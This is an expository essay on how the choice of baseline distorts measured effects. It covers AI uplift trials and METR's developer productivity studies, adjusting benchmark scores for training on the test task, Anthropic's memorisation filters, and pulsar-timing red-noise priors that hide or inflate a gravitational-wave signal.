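Suppose a developer decides that a gain of 10 percentage points requires stronger safeguards. People with only the internet succeed 30% of the time, and five successive models raise this to 38%, 46%, 54%, 62% and 70%. If each model is compared with the one before, every gain is 8 points and none reaches the threshold, even though the total gain is 40 points. Comparing each model with the internet-only group would have shown a gain of 16 points at the second model, which is above the threshold.

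The moving comparison also needs far more participants. By the same standard as before, detecting one of the 8-point steps takes roughly 550 to 600 people per group, while detecting the full 40 points takes about 20. Adding up the five small gains would give the total only if every trial used the same tasks and similar people.

One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem because a large change in absolute capability is easy to miss when the reference point rises gradually. Paskov and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake of using an outdated comparison, which no longer reflects what people can do without the new model.

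According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many of the thresholds developers publish refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison have AI. The word "uplift" doesn't make this clear, because its meaning varies. RAND researchers have used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has used it for differences between versions of a model. Anthropic's slope ratio is closer to marginal uplift, since the old slope already included some help from AI.

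The STREAM reporting standard does little to fill this gap, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote its criteria for benchmarks, not for trials with control groups. Under the standard, a developer that compares a model's benchmark score with a human score should describe how it recruited the people, how it elicited their performance and how their test differed from the model's. The checklist has no separate item on whether the people used AI. The standard also quotes a definition in which uplift studies compare AI with "status quo tools", such as internet search, but for many people those tools now include AI.

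### METR's trial of experienced developers

In software development, a control condition without AI can quickly become impractical. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked between February and June 2025 on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

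The researchers randomised tasks rather than people, so each developer served as their own control. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI tools but could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts.

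Forbidden AI use was too rare to explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings and found three cases. If that rate held throughout, correcting for it would raise the slowdown from 19% to about 20%. The developers also chose not to use AI in 16.4% of the recorded cases where they could have. This dilutes an estimate of the effect of using AI, but does not bias an estimate of the effect of allowing it. If AI had similar effects on all tasks, correcting for both the forbidden use and the non-use gives a slowdown of about 24%. Under the same assumption, such mixing can shrink a speed-up but cannot turn it into a slowdown.

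Selection is a more serious concern. The researchers acknowledged that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part, although nobody raised this during recruitment. After the trial, one developer said they were unlikely to join another because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The coin flip could not correct for this because it applied only to tasks developers had submitted.

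### People who will not work without AI

The problem grew in METR's next trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the true effect. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

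A small amount of withheld work can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 90% on those they withhold. If the withheld tasks make up a tenth of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI, the overall saving is about 13%, roughly three times the measured 4%. METR argues that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That is reassuring only if the savings on the missing tasks are not exceptionally large, and the developer's example suggests that some are.

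Selection also continued after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for one, and found it hard to say how much time a task had taken, which could cause errors in either direction.

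On balance, METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low. This is convincing as a claim about time, but less so about the value of the work, because AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this in a separate note with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document takes one hour with or without AI, while AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one.

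With AI, the engineer could complete the old mix of tasks 67% faster and the new mix, which has five times as many code changes, 200% faster. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by 124%. All three figures describe the same engineer using the same AI. The 67% figure leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI speeds up, while the 200% figure includes time saved on work that the engineer might never have done without AI.

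The tasks that developers withheld from the trial may include many of this second kind. If so, adding them would raise the estimated time saving more than it would raise the estimated gain in value.

METR has considered several other designs. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce task selection, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimate less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay seem more promising, since developers may tolerate a few days without AI more readily than months of interruptions.

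Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The workers reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that staff surveys at Anthropic have produced overestimates because respondents think about the tasks they do now that they have AI.

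METR is also cautious about its own survey. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and both had clearly overstated the gain. A survey avoids the problem of a control group that already uses AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have done without AI, and that comparison can be just as misleading.

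### When ordinary AI access is the right baseline

A control group with ordinary access to AI is sometimes the right comparison. Suppose a university where 40% of students already use AI is considering buying access for the rest. In the opening example, success would rise from 38% to 50%, and the university needs to know that 12-point gain. The gain doesn't measure what AI adds for people without it.

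The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to replace its current AI tools with a newer model, and to a developer about to release a model when competitors already offer similar ones. The competitors' models would still be available if the developer held its own back, so the marginal uplift is the best estimate of what the release would change.

Marginal uplift is a poor basis for deciding how strong safeguards should be, or whether a government needs to prepare for new threats, because both depend on what people can do in total. It is also misleading if the earlier models belong to the same developer, which could restrict them too. In the example with five models, a developer that counted only the last 8 points would ignore the 32 points from its previous releases.

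Paskov and colleagues recommend choosing a control condition that matches the decision the study will inform, and stating that choice explicitly. If the control group has ordinary access to AI, researchers also need to record which models people used and how often, because a later trial with identical instructions could have a very different baseline.

A trial with three groups can measure both absolute and marginal uplift. To test the fifth model in the example, one group would have only the internet, one would have the fourth model, and one would have the fifth. The trial would show an absolute uplift of 40 points and a marginal uplift of 8. The internet-only group could be much smaller than the other two because a 40-point difference is easy to detect, which would help if few people were willing to work without AI.

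## Adjusting scores for practice on the test task

Evaluators who compare AI models have no control group, but they can adjust scores, for instance to remove the benefit of practice. A developer can give a model practice for a test without showing it the test's questions, for example by adding thousands of similar questions to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions and answers.

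Practice can be deliberate or indirect. The developers of Qwen 1.5 put instructions and responses into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated version of this selection, which ranks documents by similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

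### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had no chat training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. To compare models at equal training compute, they fitted

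accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this training. Afterwards the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, and neither difference was statistically significant.

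Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, help distinguish the effect of practice from that of leaked answers. Evaluators usually score them by taking the option whose text the model rates as most probable, and newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions had not changed, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Making the reverse change to MMLU, by scoring the text of its options, reduced the gap from about 7 points to less than 1.

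Practice also explains much of what researchers call emergence, in which scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise abruptly. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/23 as much compute. A straight line in log compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63% before practice.

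In the paper's first version, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) wrote that emergence would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. In the published version, they wrote that it disappears gradually as practice increases, which fits the results better. Even after practice on 320,000 mathematics examples, GSM8K scores did not start to rise until 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, though this was one-seventeenth of the number needed without that practice.

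### A confounder or a route

The paper's title calls practice a confounder, but the causal diagram in its appendix shows it as a mediator. Practice can be either, depending on the question. A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts the link between them, while a *mediator* is a step through which the cause produces the outcome.

Whether to adjust scores for practice on the test task depends on the question. Adjusting helps when the question is whether newer pretraining methods get more out of the same compute, because developers changed their methods and added practice at about the same time, and the raw scores combine both effects. But practice is also one of the ways developers improved their newer models, so adjusted scores leave out part of what those models can do.

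Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 60% at equal compute. Of the 10-point gain, 7 points come from practice and 3 from better pretraining. Full practice adds 9 points for a model that has had none. Fine-tuning both models equally then raises the older model to 59%. The newer model already has 7 of the 9 points, so it gains only 2 and reaches 62%.

| Question | Scores to use | Answer |
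|---|---|---|
| Is the newer pretraining better? | 59% and 62%, both after fine-tuning | Better by 3 points |
| How much more can the newer model do as released? | 50% and 60%, both as released | 10 points more |
| What could users get from the newer model by training it further? | 62%, after fine-tuning | 2 points above its released score |

An evaluator who gives 3 points as the answer to the second question has *over-adjusted*, removing part of the effect along with the distortion. The adjustment has removed 70% of the gain. If a gain of 5 points would call for stronger safeguards, the adjusted figure would not trigger them. But the same fine-tuning shows that the newer model can reach 62%, which matters if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then train it further.

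Some practice teaches little beyond the test format. The MMLU result suggests that newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know much more. That skill has little value outside tests, so adjusting scores for it may be reasonable even when the question is about the released model. The case for adjusting is weaker for GSM8K, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems probably gets better at mathematics.

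The appendix also estimates how much of the newer models' lead did not come from practice. For GSM8K the estimate is 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.3 points. Better pretraining could therefore account for more than a quarter of the 19-point gap. For MMLU the upper bound is about 1.1 points.

### Whether equal training flattens real differences

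Fine-tuning could make models look alike for reasons unrelated to practice, such as a ceiling on scores. In the response curve behind Anthropic's index, with the steepness set to 1, a model scores about 60% if its ability is 0.4 above a benchmark's difficulty and about 40% if it is 0.4 below. If fine-tuning raises the abilities of two such models by 3, their scores become about 97% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, even though the difference in ability is the same.

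A general ceiling does not explain the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and differences due to scale remained after fine-tuning. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, even the best stayed well below 100%, and the fitted equation accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

The researchers also tested whether their training settings had favoured older models. They gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older models' settings alone, which moved the newer models' estimated lead only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. They then created a known amount of practice by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals afterwards reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

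This experiment shows that the adjustment removes the effect of practice, but not that it preserves a modest advantage from better pretraining. Testing that would require models with equal practice and a known difference in pretraining quality. The adjustment also assumes that practice saturates, so that every model ends up with the same amount. The researchers cite the older models' catching up as some evidence of saturation, but the assumption is supposed to help explain that same result.

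On five other benchmarks, the adjustment had mixed success.

| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice data did not suit these tests, since most of the practice questions had four options while MMLU Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was not significant. This supports their explanation, but they did not run a similar test for MATH. Without such a test, unsuitable practice data could explain any remaining gap, just as unquantified human discoveries could explain any rise in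 Anthropic's scores.

### Later studies that train before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on model rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put an average of 88% of model pairs in the same order after fine-tuning, compared with 76% before.

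If fine-tuning had reduced the differences between models to noise, the rankings should have agreed less. The researchers also ranked base models by how well they predicted new text before any fine-tuning, and this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78). Both results suggest that fine-tuning preserves a real ordering. They are weak evidence of the size of the gaps, because a ranking stays the same if every gap shrinks by half. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement, as the researchers excluded six where fine-tuning went wrong, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

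Zhang and colleagues call what they measure a model's "potential" and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score. Reporting both avoids over-adjustment, because a company choosing a model to train further needs to know its potential, while a company that will use the model unchanged needs the ordinary score.

Choosing the data for the shared training is also difficult. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. That variation could easily exceed the gap between two models.

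Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer, which is used to teach the model the format through reinforcement learning. The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, with a reward for matching the answer it gives most often in repeated attempts. Without the first step, the model can learn to give the same answer to almost every question. On a set of clinical cases, one model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. If several models failed in this way, they would all score the same, whatever their real differences.

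Wang and Heckel compared a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average, but the lead almost disappeared once every model had received the same practice on the test task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its advantage, so this adjustment does not erase every difference.

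The size of the reduction is less certain because most of the earlier scores came from other papers, which used their own test settings. In a similar comparison of Llama models, the base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the score of the version with reasoning training fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Equal practice should not make a model worse, so the new settings may have lowered the second score. Wang and Heckel limited answers to about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which could be too few for models that reason at length.

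### Filtering out memorised problems

Anthropic dealt with memorisation, a narrower problem than practice, in the same Mythos Preview system card as its slope test. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Because the problems and their solutions are public, some of the 13.1-point margin could come from remembered answers. Outsiders cannot check this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that outsiders lack access to the training data and that most developers publish no figures on its overlap with the tests.

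Anthropic used detectors to flag problems that its models might have memorised, then compared the models on the remaining problems. It repeated this at thresholds ranging from one that removed few problems to one that removed almost all. Its reference threshold was deliberately strict and removed 8% to 15% of each SWE-bench test. At that threshold, the margin over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. A 3.5-point reduction would leave a margin of 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

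A single adjusted figure depends on a threshold that the developer could have chosen after seeing the results. It also does not show whether the margin would keep falling under a stricter filter. In the hypothetical cases below, both models have the same margin when the filter removes 10% of the problems.

| Problems removed | Margin of model A | Margin of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 13 points |
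| 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 1 point |

Model A's margin levels off, as expected if the filter has already caught most of the memorised problems that matter. Model B's margin keeps falling, either because the mild filter missed many memorised problems or because the stricter one removes problems on which the model is truly better. Readers cannot tell from the full range which explanation is right, but they have reason not to rely on the 10-point figure.

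The strictest settings are less informative because few problems remain. If a model with a true pass rate of 80% attempts each of 30 problems once, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points. Anthropic attributes its unstable results at these settings to small samples.

Anthropic also found that as it relaxed the filter and restored flagged problems, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly level while Opus 4.6's and Sonnet 4.6's fell. The restored problems were therefore harder for the older models. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of them, but a more capable model would produce the same pattern by solving them. In that case the filter over-adjusts, and some of the lost 3.5 points reflected real ability.

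Varying the threshold cannot reveal memorised problems that the detectors miss at every threshold. It also does not remove the benefit of practice, since a model may have trained on thousands of similar software problems without memorising any of the tested ones. Anthropic's conclusion that memorisation does not explain the SWE-bench gains is reasonable, but it does not establish how much of the gains came from practice.

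Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed, and Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Two competitors' models did too, which suggests that the rewritten items were slightly easier. If they were 5 points easier, a 5-point gain from memorising the originals would not have shown up.

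On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Without tools or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly, or 15.1% counting only short responses, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. Both figures far exceed its 3.2-point gain over Opus 4.6. The model could probably have found many of those answers by searching, but the published results cannot rule out that memorisation produced the whole gain. Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of the test images were in the training data and it could not estimate their effect.

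## Pulsar timing: upper limits that fell below the planted signal

Evaluators who adjust scores or extend trend lines do not know the true size of the effect, so they cannot tell how much of it their baseline has absorbed. Astronomers who use pulsars to search for gravitational waves can measure this in simulations. They plant waves of known strength in artificial data, run their usual analysis, and count how often their upper limit falls below the planted strength. In one test, the standard 95% limits were too low about half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

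### Slow waves and slow noise

A pulsar is a collapsed star that sweeps a beam of radio waves past Earth each time it rotates. The steadiest pulsars rotate hundreds of times a second, and astronomers can predict their pulses' arrival times to within about a microsecond over many years. Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space, which makes pulses arrive early or late. Pairs of giant black holes, left behind when galaxies merge, should together produce a constant background of gravitational waves with periods of years. This background should shift the arrival times by 100 nanoseconds or less.

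Pulsars also have slow irregularities of their own. Their rotation wanders a little, and the gas between the stars delays their signals by varying amounts. Astronomers call this *red noise*, as opposed to white noise, which varies independently from one observation to the next. They describe both the red noise and the gravitational-wave background by their power at each frequency f:

P(f) = A² / (12π²) × (f / f_yr)^(−γ) × f_yr^(−3)

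Here A is the amplitude, f_yr is one cycle per year, and γ measures how strongly the power is concentrated in slow changes. For a background from black holes, theory gives γ = 13/3. For red noise, the usual analysis gives each pulsar its own A and lets γ take any value from 0 to 7.

Since 13/3 lies within that range, the red-noise term can reproduce the background exactly in any single pulsar. One pulsar's data therefore determine only the total power, which is proportional to A² of the background plus A² of the red noise. How much of that total is assigned to the baseline (the red noise) and how much to the effect (the background) depends largely on the analyst's prior.

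### A planted signal and four noise models

Hazboun, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Model Dependence of Bayesian Gravitational-Wave Background Statistics for Pulsar Timing Arrays*, created 400 artificial datasets with white noise and a gravitational-wave background of amplitude 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The amplitude is roughly the fraction by which the waves stretch distances, and all amplitudes below are in units of 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers gave the pulsars no red noise, then calculated 95% upper limits on the amplitude under four different assumptions about red noise.

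| Red noise in the analysis | Share of limits above the planted amplitude |
|---|---|
| None | About 93% |
| In every pulsar, uniform prior on its amplitude | About 50% |
| In every pulsar, log-uniform prior on its amplitude | 87% |
| Switched on or off in each pulsar ("dropout") | 93% |

To the researchers' knowledge, every earlier Bayesian limit from pulsar timing had used uniform priors, the choice that failed half the time. Amplitude estimates were also 10% to 40% too low, depending on the model and prior. Even with log-uniform priors, which lowered the typical estimate by only about 7%, an analyst was three to seven times more likely to underestimate the background than to overestimate it.

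The limits were reliable in the early years of the simulated data, when white noise still hid the background. They started to fail after about seven years, when the background became stronger than the white noise at the lowest frequencies and the data became sensitive enough to reveal it.

Data without red noise are an extreme test of a model that puts red noise in every pulsar. Hazboun and colleagues also tested only one planted amplitude, so the shares in the table would differ for a weaker or stronger background. They consider such limits acceptable as long as the analyst clearly states the model behind them. But readers who expect a 95% limit to be wrong one time in 20 would be badly misled.

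### Why a uniform prior hides the signal

A uniform prior makes a red-noise amplitude between 1 and 10 ten times as probable as one between 0.1 and 1, whereas a log-uniform prior makes the two ranges equally probable. Under the uniform prior, substantial red noise is therefore probable in every pulsar before the data are considered, and the analysis attributes part of the slow power in each pulsar to that noise.

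The errors do not average out. Red-noise power cannot be negative, so each pulsar's red-noise term can take power away from the background but cannot add any. Suppose ten pulsars have no red noise, and the measured power in each happens to equal the background's power exactly, with a standard error of 30%. An analyst who knows there is no red noise gets a 95% upper limit on the background's power that is 16% above the true value. If the analyst instead gives every pulsar its own red-noise term and treats all values of power as equally likely, the limit is 36% below the true value.

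Astronomers had included red noise in the model for every pulsar because they considered this the conservative choice. It makes a false detection less likely, but it also makes an upper limit more likely to fall below the true signal. Hazboun and colleagues note that leaving out red noise altogether would give the highest limits, since any slow power would then count as gravitational-wave background.

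Their dropout method is a compromise that adds a switch to each pulsar's red-noise term, so the analysis explores settings with the term on and off. Without evidence either way, the term is on only one time in eleven. In the simulations without red noise, the switches were nearly always off. When the researchers gave four pulsars red noise of various strengths, the switches for those pulsars were mostly on by the end of the 15 simulated years, and the estimates of the background were just as accurate.

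The method still depends on the odds chosen, and the researchers did not test other values. If many pulsars had red noise too weak to overcome those odds, the analysis would attribute some of it to the background. This would raise the upper limit, which is safer than lowering it, but the same error would bias an estimate of the background upward.

### Jupiter's orbit as a second flexible baseline

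Earth's motion around the Sun changes the arrival time of a pulse by up to about 500 seconds. Astronomers therefore convert arrival times to the times a clock at the Solar System's centre of mass would record, using an *ephemeris*, a set of calculated positions of the Sun and planets. *Modeling the Uncertainties of Solar-System Ephemerides for Robust Gravitational-Wave Searches* (Vallisneri, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) explains how an error in Jupiter's orbit can resemble gravitational waves. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Solar System's mass, so an error of 50 kilometres in its position moves the calculated centre by about 50 metres. Light takes 170 nanoseconds to travel that far, which is longer than the delays expected from the waves. Jupiter also takes 12 years to orbit the Sun, so over a decade the error looks like a slow drift.

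Pulsar astronomers had treated ephemerides as exact until NANOGrav, a North American collaboration, analysed its 11-year dataset. Arzoumanian, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The NANOGrav 11-Year Data Set*, report that the upper limit varied from 1.53 to 1.79 depending on the ephemeris. When they added a flexible model with 11 parameters, six of them for Jupiter's orbit, all the ephemerides gave the same limit, 1.45, which NANOGrav published as its main result.

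The flexible model thus gave a lower limit than any of the fixed ephemerides. As in the nine-model example, a limit that tightens when the baseline becomes more flexible is suspect, because the flexible model may have absorbed a real signal. But the limit could also have fallen for a valid reason, if errors in the ephemerides had created a false signal and the flexible model removed it. NANOGrav acknowledged both possibilities and could not distinguish between them with 11 years of data.

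Simulations by Vallisneri and colleagues showed that both could happen. When they analysed data without gravitational waves using a slightly wrong ephemeris, they found false evidence for a background. This evidence was weak in 11 years of data but stronger in 15, because an incomplete baseline is easier to mistake for an effect in a longer series. The flexible model removed the false evidence. But when they planted a background, the model also suppressed the evidence for it in the 11-year data, even at amplitudes close to the published limit. With 15 years of data, they could detect the background about as well with the flexible model as without it.

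Results from a newer ephemeris hint that the flexible model absorbed something real. This ephemeris used measurements from the Juno spacecraft, and its makers judged its orbit for Jupiter at least four times as accurate as earlier ones. Without the flexible model, it gave the highest limit of the five ephemerides that Vallisneri and colleagues tested, 1.94, and the strongest evidence for a background. The Bayes factor was 41, meaning that a model with a background predicted the data 41 times as well as one without. The flexible model reduced the Bayes factor to 0.9. If the signal had come only from errors in Jupiter's orbit, a more accurate orbit should have weakened it. However, the older ephemerides did not show a steady trend, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

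### A limit of 1.45 and an estimate of 2.4

*Prior volume effect inflates the gravitational-wave background in pulsar timing arrays* (Dai, Zaldarriaga and Ali-Haïmoud, 2026) reports that NANOGrav's standard analysis of 15 years of data gives an amplitude of 2.4, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 3.1. The whole interval is above the earlier limit of 1.45. Hazboun and colleagues had already reanalysed the 11-year data with different assumptions about red noise, while keeping the flexible model of Jupiter's orbit.

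| Red noise in the 11-year analysis | Ephemeris | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Flexible | 1.45 |
| Uniform prior | Fixed | 1.53 to 1.79 |
| Log-uniform prior | Flexible | 2.1 |
| Dropout | Flexible | 3.0 |

Changing only the red-noise prior raises the limit to 2.1, within the later interval. With dropout, the limit is 3.0, above the later central estimate. Hazboun and colleagues caution that this figure depends on the odds in the dropout method and is not a firm astronomical result. Changing the treatment of red noise is therefore enough to remove the conflict. The ephemeris model matters less, since even the Juno-based ephemeris gave a limit of only 1.94 with uniform red-noise priors, just inside the interval.

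Pulsar J1909−3744 shows how the absorption works in real data. The original analysis found the pulsar's red noise significant, but the dropout analysis switched its red-noise term off most of the time. When always on, the term could absorb power that a background shared by all the pulsars describes better.

Astronomers had also used the low limits to test theories of how black holes grow and merge, and Hazboun and colleagues advised more caution about the conclusions. Those conclusions depend on the limits' hidden assumption about red noise, even if the astronomers who drew them never saw the original analysis.

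### How another prior can inflate the signal

Part of the conflict could also come from the current estimate being too high. The 15-year analysis uses log-uniform priors for red noise. Dai and colleagues say astronomers adopted these priors partly because of simulations with little or no red noise. In real data, most pulsars have significant red noise, and Dai and colleagues argue that the log-uniform prior then moves the estimate more than two standard deviations above the values that fit the data best.

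In their simplified calculation, the weight that one pulsar gives to a possible background depends on how much room that background leaves for red noise. With a log-uniform prior, the weight is

weight = ln(largest red-noise power allowed / smallest red-noise power allowed)

Suppose the pulsar's total slow power is 1, known to within 0.3 either way. If the background accounts for half of it, the red-noise power must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the weight is ln 4, or 1.4. If the background accounts for all of it, the red-noise power can be anything from 0.3 down to the minimum the prior allows. For a typical pulsar with the standard prior, that minimum is about 10⁻¹¹ of the total, so the weight is 24. The odds in favour of the stronger background are therefore 17 to 1 with one such pulsar and about 300 to 1 with two.

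Most of the 17 to 1 ratio comes from red noise too weak to detect. Raising the prior's lowest amplitude a thousandfold would reduce the ratio to about 7 to 1, even though red noise at that new minimum would still be undetectable. Dai and colleagues also found that moving the lower end of the prior changed the estimated background in the real data.

If the prior treats all values of red-noise power as equally likely, the weight is the width of the allowed range. It is 0.6 if the background accounts for half the power and 0.3 if it accounts for all of it, so the same pulsar's data now favour the weaker background by 2 to 1. The baseline is equally flexible under both priors, and the prior alone determines whether that flexibility inflates the signal or hides it.

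To measure the effect in the 15-year data, Dai and colleagues compared the best-fitting background with the one the standard analysis favors. The favored background fits the data about 800 times worse, even with the red noise in every pulsar adjusted to suit it. But it allows about 180,000 times as much of the red-noise prior, which more than makes up for the poorer fit. Nearly all of this increase comes from 27 pulsars whose slow power is well measured and close to the background's. Adding pulsars would not solve the problem, because each adds its own red-noise prior.

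They tried several alternatives, all with γ fixed at 13/3.

| Method | Amplitude | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard log-uniform prior | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.1 |
| Prior uniform in power | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Red-noise distribution estimated from all the pulsars | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Best fit at each amplitude, without a prior | 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

If these lower estimates are right, NANOGrav's old limit of 1.45 was less wrong than it seemed. But the prior uniform in power is not a general remedy, because it put the limit 36% too low in the example with ten quiet pulsars. Estimating the distribution of red noise from the pulsars is more convincing, because the analyst does not have to guess whether they are quiet or noisy. Hong and colleagues estimated the spread between laboratory tasks in a similar way, but with five tasks instead of 67 pulsars.

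The argument is new and has mainly been tested on one dataset. Dai and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of European data that also estimated the distribution of red noise from the pulsars. That analysis left the amplitude at γ = 13/3 unchanged, and they have not yet established why.

### A pattern that single-pulsar noise cannot imitate

Both biases arise because red noise and gravitational waves look alike in a single pulsar. They look different in pairs of pulsars. Gravitational waves passing Earth affect the pulses from every direction at once, so the delays of two pulsars are correlated, and the strength of the correlation depends on the angle θ between them in the sky. Ronald Hellings and George Downs derived the pattern from general relativity in 1983:

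correlation = 1/2 − x/4 + (3/2) x ln x, where x = (1 − cos θ)/2

Red noise in one pulsar is unrelated to red noise in another. Clock errors shift the measured pulse arrival times of all pulsars together, while errors in the estimated position of the Solar System's centre of mass have opposite effects on pulsars on opposite sides of the sky.

| Source of the delays | Pulsars close together | 90° apart | Opposite directions |
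|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Red noise in each pulsar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ephemeris errors | 1 | 0 | −1 |

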